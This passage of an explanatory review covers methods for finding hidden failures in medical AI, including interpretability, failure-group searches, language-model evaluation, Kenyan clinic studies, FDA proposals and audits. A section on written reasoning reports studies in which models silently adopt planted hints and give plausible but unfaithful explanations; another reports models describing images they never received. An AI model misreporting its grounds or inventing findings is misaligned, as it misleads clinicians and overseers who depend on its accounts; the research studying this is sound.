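The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one image. A person or a language model then looks at the images in which a feature is strongest and names the feature. The method needs internal activity from many images, but no labels.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to foundation models for medical images. The features accounted for up to 94% of the variation in the numbers the models use to represent images. Just 10 features recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. A language model could describe specific features in words, and the team could use text to search for matching images. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*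 (2025) applies the method to a language model that reads X-rays, and cites a 2024 study that used it to look for biological features in a pathology model.

These results make the method promising for finding faults, since a feature for chest drains could appear in the list even if nobody had thought to look for one. But the figures measure how well the features describe the model's activity, not how often the method catches an error. A shortcut that appears in 1 image in 500 adds very little to the total reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

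A feature's name can also mislead. If the images in which a feature is strongest all show both a collapsed lung and a drain, a language model might name the feature "collapsed lung", which would hide the shortcut the investigator was looking for. As with probes, a feature may also be present without affecting the diagnosis. The investigator can check by setting its *z* to zero, rebuilding the activity and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

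### Automatic search for failing groups

Other methods start from the model's mistakes and look for what they have in common, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did by clustering X-rays. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) uses written reports and scan records as well as images. The method needs the model's answers and the correct diagnoses, but not the model's weights or training data, so an outside investigator could use it on a closed product.

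A separate model first converts each patient's image, report and scan record into a list of numbers. A clustering program then groups patients who are similar both in these numbers and in how the tested model classified them. Finally, the software takes a group that the model often misclassified and compares the words in its records with those in the records of correctly classified patients who have the same diagnosis. Words that are much more common in the misclassified group suggest what went wrong.

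Liu and colleagues tested this by building faults into models. They trained one model on data in which medical devices, such as tubes, appeared mainly in patients without a collapsed lung, and a second on data with very few side views of enlarged hearts. For a third, they reversed 30% of the labels on abnormal front views. The software then found a group of images, and the table shows what share of the ten most typical images in that group actually belonged to the faulty group.

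| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and scan records | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Reports and scan records | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Scan records only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All errors, without grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The search worked best for side views, partly because the scan records include the view. For wrong labels, several versions did no better than looking at all the model's errors. The word lists were often more helpful than the percentages. They included "tube" and "line" for the first fault and "lateral" for the second. For the third, "portable" stood out, but an investigator would have to recognise it as a sign of a front view.

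The test was easier than real use in two ways. The faulty group made up 20% of the test images, whereas a dangerous subtype may account for 5% of cases or fewer. The software could also return up to five groups, and the researchers, who already knew which images were in the faulty group, scored only the closest match. A hospital without that knowledge would have to examine every group, and some would probably be chance collections of difficult cases.

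### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They trained models to rely on a planted signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one case, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They also trained models that did not rely on these signals, and compared the explanations from the two groups.

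Heat maps did fairly well when the investigator knew about the tag and chose images that contained it. For the hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the sound model's maps of the same images scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. A highlighted marker by itself is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, which is why the swapping experiment on COVID-19 X-rays mattered. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

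A map cannot highlight the tag if the investigator happens to look only at images without it. The faulty model's maps differed from the sound model's on such images, but an investigator with only one model could not make that comparison.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

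| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output depends on a feature that the investigator has named in advance. Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations raised some doubt, lowering the model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, since they know which parts of an image should matter. Expertise in machine learning may not be enough, since some developers published heat maps of COVID-19 detectors without noticing a shortcut.

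*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published later in 2022, is more hopeful. It concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain traces of a shortcut that people usually fail to notice.

The skin-lesion study is better evidence that inspection can uncover something unexpected. The dermatologists noticed the pink backgrounds without being told to look for them, and the colour experiment confirmed that the backgrounds affected the scores. But the faults in those classifiers had not been planted, so the study cannot show how many others the dermatologists missed. Liu and colleagues did plant faults, and their software often found them without being given a description of them, although the conditions were favourable.

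An investigator who suspects nothing in particular would therefore do best to start with one of these two approaches, then test each suspicion it raises by altering images. A hospital with a closed product can't train a generator against it, so it has to search for failing groups instead. That search needs correct diagnoses for enough of the patients the system fails, and collecting them may take years if the failing group is rare.

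## Diagnostic systems built on language models

A system that labels X-rays or scores sepsis risk gives every answer in the same form, so investigators can count its mistakes and look for what they have in common. A language model writes text, often several paragraphs for each case. Hospitals can still test it on stored cases, run it silently or put it through a trial, but first they have to decide what counts as a right answer.

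### What changes when the output is text

If a language model names the correct disease first in 50 of 100 cases and somewhere among its five suggestions in 75, its sensitivity is 50% or 75%, depending on whether only the first suggestion counts. The tester also has to decide whether "chest infection" counts as pneumonia. Specificity is even harder to define, because a list of five diagnoses for a patient with one disease always includes at least four wrong ones. These systems usually have no alert threshold to adjust, so a hospital that wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each case) and test the system again.

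One answer also contains many claims. If there are ten, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 82%.

Small differences in wording can change a language model's answer. In one Kenyan clinic network, a model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A model can also give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness, but rewording the question may still change the answer.

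A test that asks each question once cannot measure this instability. Suppose two systems both score 80%. System A is always right about the same 80% of cases, while system B has an 80% chance of being right each time it is asked about any case. If a tester asks every question five times, A is right all five times on 80% of cases and B on 33%. Taking the majority of five answers would raise B's accuracy to 94% but would not help A, which gets the same cases wrong every time.

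Developers also replace these models every few months, often faster than researchers can finish a trial. A hospital may not control when the model changes, because the vendor of the diagnostic product often rents the underlying model from another company, which can update it.

### How testers score the answers

Exam questions are the easiest test to run, since each has an agreed answer. Bang notes in a review of medical tests for language models that models now routinely outscore humans on licensing exams, but that researchers know little about how this carries over to practice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually a short list of options, whereas a doctor has to find out the facts first. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, which is a form of leakage. A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 75% of the rest right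 scores 80%.

Evaluators use simulated patients, played from a script by a trained actor or another language model, to test whether the system asks for the right facts. But the script contains an answer to every question its writer expected, and an actor may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would. A system can therefore do well without coping with vague or contradictory accounts.

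Clinicians can also grade free text directly. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated answers to 507 written Kenyan cases without knowing whether a model or a clinician had produced them. The physicians used a five-point scale and 11 criteria, including accuracy and safety. Hiding the source removes one kind of bias, but graders still disagree, and a fluent answer may score higher than it deserves.

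A response can also follow guidelines in nearly every respect and still contain a dangerous error, such as recommending the wrong drug. In a review of 1,469 real consultations from the Kenyan clinics, physicians judged 1,455 of the model's responses to be fully or mostly in line with local guidelines and 115 to contain a harmful recommendation, so at least 101 responses received both ratings.

Having a second model do the grading is much cheaper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) suggests that experts grade 1,000 reports by hand instead of 10,000, and that a model trained on their grades do the rest. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this kind of work. The saving is real, but the grader's own errors affect the result. Suppose 4% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful. It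 will report a rate of 8.4%. A hospital that knows both error rates from the hand-graded sample can recover the true figure:

(8.4% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 4%

The correction gives the right average but does not identify which harmful answers the grader missed. If the two models learned from similar text, they may make the same mistake about a drug, much as the five networks at Stanford missed many of the same brain bleeds.

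### Answering questions about missing images

Many language models also accept images. A tester can check whether a model uses them by asking the same questions with the image, without it, and with a different image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested several leading models of the time on diagnostic questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored about 81% with the images and 68% without them. The text alone often gives strong clues. If a question describes a 60-year-old smoker coughing blood, a doctor would also guess lung cancer without seeing the scan.

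A further test used 175 questions chosen because they should be impossible to answer without the image. With the image removed, GPT-5 scored about 38%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, perhaps because it had memorised some questions or picked up patterns in the options. The older GPT-4o scored about 3%, mostly because it declined to answer. Declining is the right response when a scan is missing, but it was scored as a mistake. Replacing the image with one that matched a wrong option also lowered accuracy sharply, so the models did not ignore the images altogether.

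*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, and that these descriptions were biased towards disease. The team also trained a model that ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without access to any X-rays. A high score on those questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

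A model's tendency to describe images it has not received would matter in a hospital when an upload fails or a scan goes to the wrong record. The resulting report might mention "mild opacity at the left base" and look like any other. A hospital can check for this by sending the model 200 requests without an image and counting how many responses describe findings. If none do, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, at least for requests worded in the same way. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the model changes, since newer models may behave differently.

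### Whether the written reasons are the real grounds

A language model that writes out reasons for its diagnosis can still be opaque. Its reasons may be plausible, meaning that a reader finds them convincing, without being faithful to what actually determined the answer. For example, a model could diagnose pneumonia because the referral note mentions it, then write a convincing paragraph about shadows in the lungs.

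Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question as it stands, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a note that a senior colleague favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasons mention it:

faithfulness = answers that changed to the hint and mention it / all answers that changed to the hint

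If 120 answers change to B and 30 of them mention the colleague, faithfulness is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway, so researchers also need to measure how often answers change without a hint.

On medical questions, language models' explanations are often poor accounts of how they reached their answers. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models*, added cues to the text or images of chest X-ray questions and examined the explanations from six models. On a measure of whether the explanation credited the cue, commercial models scored 25.0% and openly available ones 1.4%, although some of the open models were just as accurate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of three commercial models, found that they readily adopted hints about medical questions without acknowledging them. Removing steps from the models' written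 reasoning often left the answer unchanged, which suggests that those steps had not produced it.

General tests gave similar results. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and the figures may not hold for the newer ones.

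The test covers only hints that researchers thought to plant, and a model that leaves out a hint may still have used the reasons it does list. Written steps are probably more trustworthy when the task needs them, as in a long dose calculation. But a doctor who reads a single answer cannot tell whether its reasons are faithful. The reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. If one reason given is that the patient's potassium is high, the doctor can look up the level, and the diagnosis needs a second look if the level is not high. Even if every claim is correct, the diagnosis may rest on something the answer does not mention.

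### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Most studies of these systems do not use real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated situations and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials. Language models helped sort the studies, so some may be in the wrong category, but such errors are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

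Two studies from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, examined a system used in routine care. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice.

| | Review of records | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July–September 2024 | April–July 2025 |
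| Tool | Version 1, started by pressing a button | Version 2, ran automatically with green, yellow or red alerts |
| Size | 1,469 consultations | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Harmful advice, judged from the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 115 harmful recommendations, 67 carried into the final notes | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of records in which physicians rated 37 of the tool's 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns and 78 as minor. Officers adopted 25 of the 115 fully and 42 partly. In 118 consultations, the tool's advice led officers to remove all or part of a risk in their own first notes. In another 362, the tool gave helpful guidance about a risk, but the officer kept to the original plan. Officers therefore at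 least partly followed 58% of the harmful advice but only about a quarter of the helpful advice.

This apparent over-reliance on bad advice may simply reflect officers leaving their original decisions unchanged. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer could follow such advice without changing anything, whereas following a correction takes effort. The grading was also uneven, with one of the 30 evaluators accounting for 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

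*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients. Treatment failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of physicians judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in.

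Failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1. The adjustment reversed the difference between the raw rates, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, and another supplied 90 with and 585 without. If failures were more common in clinics where more patients were seen with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

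Both studies can be right because they measured different things. The review counted bad advice, while the trial measured the net effect of good and bad advice on patients, most of whom recover from a minor infection whatever the officer writes. Suppose one in 20 harmful recommendations carried into the notes causes a treatment failure, and one in 20 of the risks the tool removes would have caused one. At the rates in the review, the tool would cause 2.3 failures per 1,000 patients and prevent 4.0, a net reduction of 1.7. A trial would need nearly 100,000 patients in each group to detect that reduction from a base of 20 per 1,000, and more after allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same officer. The Kenyan trial had the power to detect only a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%.

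The tool had also changed between the studies. In the trial, reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe, compared with 7.8% of responses in the earlier review. The samples and rating scales differed, so the lower rate does not prove that version 2 was safer.

The trial's evidence is too weak to support the abstract's claim that the tool is safe. The paper acknowledges that the trial could not detect rare serious harm and that similar results in the two groups do not establish equal safety. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal most missed cancers or the effects of untreated high blood pressure. The trial does show that officers with the tool kept better records. Reviewers were more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, but it is still unknown whether patients benefit.

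### What the FDA has asked

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years.

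The agency has almost no products of this kind to learn from. MedTech Dive and Mesko found no authorised ones on the market. Innolitics, however, describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 in which a language model handles the conversation and decisions follow a fixed protocol. These sources may differ on whether such a limited use counts.

The FDA proposes to rate risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. It would then test a product roughly as doctors are tested. Makers would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Innolitics, these would include repeated runs, paraphrased questions, long conversations and attempts to push the software outside its intended use. Both false reassurance and sending everyone to the emergency department would count as failures. Makers would test the finished product because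 its prompts and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves.

Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options, which include testing on stored patient data, running the device silently, and conducting prospective studies, though the FDA might not require the last of these for every product. The FDA asks how large these studies should be and whether independent organisations could run some of the tests.

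The FDA's most important question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might regularly rerun benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to a model that another company supplies.

Rerunning a fixed set of cases can detect such a change overnight, provided the maker compares the answers case by case as well as the average score. Suppose a product gets 450 of 500 cases right before an update. Afterwards it gets 30 of those 450 wrong but corrects 30 of its earlier mistakes. Its score is still 90%, but if the 30 new errors all involve children with fever, the update has created a systematic error.

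RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Innolitics strongly favours trading early evidence for monitoring, arguing that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and test only one version of a product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would make this trade, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use a similar one that its guidance already allows for other devices. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

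Earlier consultations divided people in similar ways. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval. When the FDA later asked about measuring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted makers to do it, and companies opposed new universal requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

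The proposed exchange would be reasonable for a product whose mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, such as one that suggests a cream for poison ivy. It is much riskier for a product that tells patients whether their chest pain needs urgent care. To find missed emergencies, the maker would have to follow up with patients who were told they didn't need urgent care, not just review their conversations.

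## How an audit is done and whether it finds failures sooner

An audit is a planned search for a system's failures, with the methods and findings recorded. Validation estimates how accurate a system is, and monitoring tracks changes in that accuracy. The system described earlier, which finds 92% of cancers overall but only 35% of a rare type, could pass both because the 92% figure is correct and stays the same. An auditor would collect the missed cancers and look for what they have in common.

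### The stages of a medical audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method for auditing AI products to medicine. It recommends that auditors look for a system's worst possible mistake instead of its best performance.

The audit starts with scoping, when the auditors write down the system's intended use and expected benefit. Software that detects hip fractures, for example, might be used to read X-rays of emergency patients so that they get surgery faster. Even this step can expose a problem, such as a hospital planning to use the software on patients its maker never intended it for.

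Next comes mapping. The auditors trace the path from taking the X-ray to treating the patient, list what could go wrong at each step, and score each failure for harm and likelihood. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. In the hip-fracture audit described below, harm ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and likelihood from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). With invented scores, multiplied together, part of such a table might be:

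| Possible failure | Harm | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses a fracture and the patient goes home | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Software flags a deformed but unbroken hip | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Software misreads a hip with a metal implant | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Upload fails and staff see no result | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Auditors can add a third score for how easily staff would catch the failure in time. They should use the ranking only to decide what to examine first. In this table, a rare but potentially fatal failure ranks below a frequent nuisance, so Liu and colleagues warn against treating any score as a threshold for safety.

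The auditors then collect documents and data, including earlier test results, descriptions of the training data and, if possible, the model itself. They use these to carry out three kinds of test.

In exploratory error analysis, auditors go through the system's false positives and false negatives, looking for shared features and for mistakes that no doctor would make. In subgroup testing, they measure performance for different groups of patients. Some groups, such as age bands, are already in the records, but someone often has to label task-specific groups, such as types of fracture. These comparisons involve many small groups, so an apparent gap needs to be confirmed in a larger sample. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) adds that auditors should report their statistical power and how they allowed for testing many groups. In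 adversarial testing, auditors alter the inputs or seek out the hardest cases to see how badly the system can fail, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the side markers on X-rays.

The last stage is reflection, when the auditors decide what to do about the failures. A maker can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital usually can't, but it can have a doctor check certain patients, stop using the software for them, or stop using it altogether. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital switches the software off.

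### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), includes a full audit of this kind, which she and her colleagues published in 2022. The audited system was a 172-layer network trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, half of them with fractures, it had an AUROC of 0.994. Five radiologists who read the same images had a combined AUROC of 0.969.

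The team had fixed the alert threshold in advance, using the development data. At that threshold, the system found 95.5% of the fractures in Adelaide but only 75% of those at Stanford University Hospital in California. The Stanford sample had just 40 fractures, so the true figure there could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, still well below the Adelaide result. The AUROC at Stanford was still 0.98 because the system ranked broken hips above intact ones, even though it gave the broken hips much lower scores than before. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 88%. They had no good explanation for the shift.

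Testing by sex, age and type of fracture revealed nothing alarming. The team found the next fault only when a radiologist reviewed the system's ten errors on the 400 Adelaide images and noticed several hips with abnormal bone. The team then relabelled the images and found six such hips, with Paget's disease (which distorts bone) or a badly deformed joint. The system was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all 400. With so few cases, the true error rate could be between about 19% and 81%. The larger Adelaide test set of 4,577 images probably contained more abnormal hips, but the team relabelled only the 400.

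The system also missed one badly displaced fracture that "even a lay person would recognise as completely abnormal", Oakden-Rayner said in *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022). In heat maps, the network seemed to concentrate on a curve along the inner edge of the hip and often ignored breaks on the outer edge. This might explain the miss, because a displaced fragment that continued the curve could look like intact bone. The team called this explanation speculative and did not test it.

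Before any doctor relied on the system, the audit found that its threshold would have been unusable at Stanford and that its performance on patients with abnormal hips was suspect. An ordinary external validation would also have found the threshold problem if it had reported sensitivity as well as AUROC. The finding about abnormal hips is better evidence for auditing, because no standard breakdown of the results would have included those patients as a group.

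### What an auditor needs access to

| Access | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing inputs and watching the score | Measuring sensitivity |
| Outputs, patient data and diagnoses | Reviewing errors, testing subgroups, searching for failing groups | Gradient heat maps and probes |
| Model weights | Heat maps, probes, training image generators against the model | Checking whether test patients were also in the training data |
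| Training data | Finding leakage, missing groups and badly chosen labels | Knowing how the system performs at a new hospital |

An auditor can learn a lot from a model's outputs alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed or a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each copy three times. It could only enter invented patients and see their predicted risk, and it was not told which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A run typically took about 15 minutes.

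Seeing the weights barely helped the auditor. For two networks, the formula the auditor wrote reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the outputs when the auditor had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. An earlier experiment, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. The training records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as if families had taken these patients home to die, so the network underestimated their risk. The language model found this group in all six runs where it could do calculations, and it did as well from predictions alone as with the weights.

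Both experiments used models with a few named inputs, which an auditor can vary one at a time. An X-ray has too many pixels to test this way. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to a model's weights lets auditors interpret it more thoroughly and attack it more effectively. The skin-lesion study supports this, because the researchers needed the complete models to train the generators that revealed the pink backgrounds.

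Outputs also cannot show whether an odd pattern is an error. A model that gives asthma patients a low risk of dying from pneumonia may be describing the records correctly. In the stroke study, the auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% held up in patients who entered the trial later. To settle such questions, auditors need sufficiently detailed data on real patients with known diagnoses. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of one model that predicted reoffending and another that predicted health coverage, and found that anonymising the data or removing detail could make comparisons between groups much less accurate.

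Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority, because errors on training cases often have little to do with errors in use. A description of the data is usually enough, and makers can share it more easily. An auditor who knew that the risk score predicted cost would have known what to test. At a minimum, makers should let hospitals run their own cases through the system and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats this as the minimum, partly because the same tests still work after a maker redesigns the model.

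### Who should do the audit

Makers can audit a system most deeply and repair the faults they find, because they have the weights, the training data and the engineers. But they lose sales if they publish a serious fault, and they rarely learn what happened to patients. The hip-fracture audit was partly an audit by makers, because several of its authors had developed the network. They published its faults, but they had no product on the market to protect.

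Hospitals have the data on patients' outcomes and the strongest reason to protect those patients, but they may hesitate to criticise a system they have just bought and reorganised their staff around. Many also lack people who understand both medicine and statistics. Australia and New Zealand's college of radiologists recommends that each department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly, but Liu and colleagues report concerns that such people are rare. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a less demanding first step, modelled on the meetings where surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff would reconstruct individual AI failures, including the inputs, the software version and what the user saw, which ordinary incident reports often omit.

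An outside auditor has less to gain from a clean result, provided the maker does not choose and pay it, but it depends on others for access. Zaccour and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which a company appears cooperative but hides its system's faults by handing over poor data. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, envisage an independent auditor with technical, clinical and regulatory expertise, perhaps appointed by a government.

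No public body seems to be responsible for regularly searching diagnostic systems for hidden failures. Several organisations do parts of this work, such as ECRI and the outside bodies that check diagnostic software before sale in the European Union. Companies have also entered the field, including Aival in London, whose founder co-wrote the paper by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit on searching for failing groups. University researchers have found many of the best-known faults, but they choose what to study and have no duty to check a system again.

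The cost of an audit depends mostly on confirming diagnoses. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes software that completes an audit in under ten minutes for less than 50 cents, which presumably excludes the cost of collecting the cases. By contrast, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that if 1% of cases involve serious harm, about 1,000 cases must be reviewed to expect ten examples. At five minutes per case, a doctor would need about 83 hours to review them.

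### Whether an audit shortens detection time

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The audit names a subgroup on which the system really does fail.
2. Once someone has named the subgroup, a small number of cases is enough to show the failure.
3. Someone with authority acts on the result.

The second is the easiest to check. At the screening site in the earlier calculation, where the system finds 60% of cases of one subtype instead of 90%, naming the subtype cuts the time needed to detect the failure from about five years to six months.

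An audit before the system enters use can find failures sooner because it can draw on old cases. Suppose the auditor suspects the right subtype, and the site has 50 stored cases of it from the past two years. The site runs them through the system and rejects the system if it misses ten or more. A system with 90% sensitivity would fail this test 2.5% of the time, and one with 60% sensitivity would fail it more than 99.9% of the time. The site finds the fault before the system is used on any live patient, so the detection time is zero.

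Doctors also diagnosed the patients in stored cases without the software, so the records include diagnoses it would have missed. Once the software starts clearing people, those misses disappear from the records. Stored cases still leave out patients whom nobody ever diagnosed.

Suppose the auditors flag the wrong subgroup, such as patients with pacemakers, for whom the system has the expected 90% sensitivity. The system passes and goes into use with the real fault still in it. How long the fault lasts depends on what the site does next.

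| Result of the audit | What the site does during use | Time needed to show the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right subgroup | – | None, found before use |
| Wrong subgroup | Tests 20 groups, including the faulty one | 1 year |
| Wrong subgroup | Watches overall sensitivity | 5 years |
| Wrong subgroup | Watches overall sensitivity but never hears of half the misses | Never |

A mistaken audit does little harm if the site keeps testing other groups, but it does real harm if a clean report persuades the site to stop. In that case, the audit would have to name the right subgroup at least 80% of the time to beat routine testing of the 20 groups, since a 20% chance of a five-year wait already means an average wait of one year. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how audits fail, points out that the same clean result can mean that there is no gap, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group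 was too small to tell.

We don't know how often real audits name the right subgroup. The 69 successes in 72 runs are encouraging, but the flaws were large and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. The auditor also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Across all the models, 60% of the checkable reports failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. When there was a planted flaw, the auditor nearly always listed it first, but a hospital would not know whether its own model had a flaw like that. It could at least check each claim by querying the model again, which requires no patients.

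A correct finding also does not guarantee action. An audit would have done little to speed up the response to the fault in pulse oximeters, because researchers had reported it decades before the FDA's first warning.

### What a study of detection time would look like

No published study seems to have compared how long errors last with and without an audit or an inspection of the model. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which collected 36 public AI incidents, not specifically medical ones. In 19 of them, no monitoring alarm went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for faults in how people had evaluated the system, but there were only five of these faults. The study does not separate audits from complaints, and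 it can include only errors that somebody found.

A direct test could use silent running, which would let researchers plant faults without harming anyone. They would give hospitals a system altered to score one kind of patient too low, and randomly assign half the hospitals to audit it as well as monitor it. The main outcome would be the time until someone responsible identified the fault. The researchers would also count false reports of faults and staff hours, and include some unaltered systems so that hospitals could not assume theirs was faulty. If 40% of hospitals found the fault within six months by monitoring alone and 80% with an audit as well, about 20 hospitals with faulty systems in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

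Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a second study could give auditors old versions of systems whose faults are now known, along with only the documents available when each version was released. The auditors would have to not have heard of the faults, which rules out famous cases.

### Whether plain subgroup testing is enough

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for interpretability. With 50 stored cases in each of 20 groups, the site could test every group before use and flag any group with 13 or more misses, without looking inside the model or suspecting a fault in advance. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one group would be about 2%, and the chance of catching the faulty subtype would be nearly 99%.

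The evidence largely favours the sceptic. In the stroke study, a simple script found all 24 planted flaws, although its writers knew which kinds to look for. The hip-fracture team found the abnormal bones by reviewing errors, while the heat maps led only to an untested guess.

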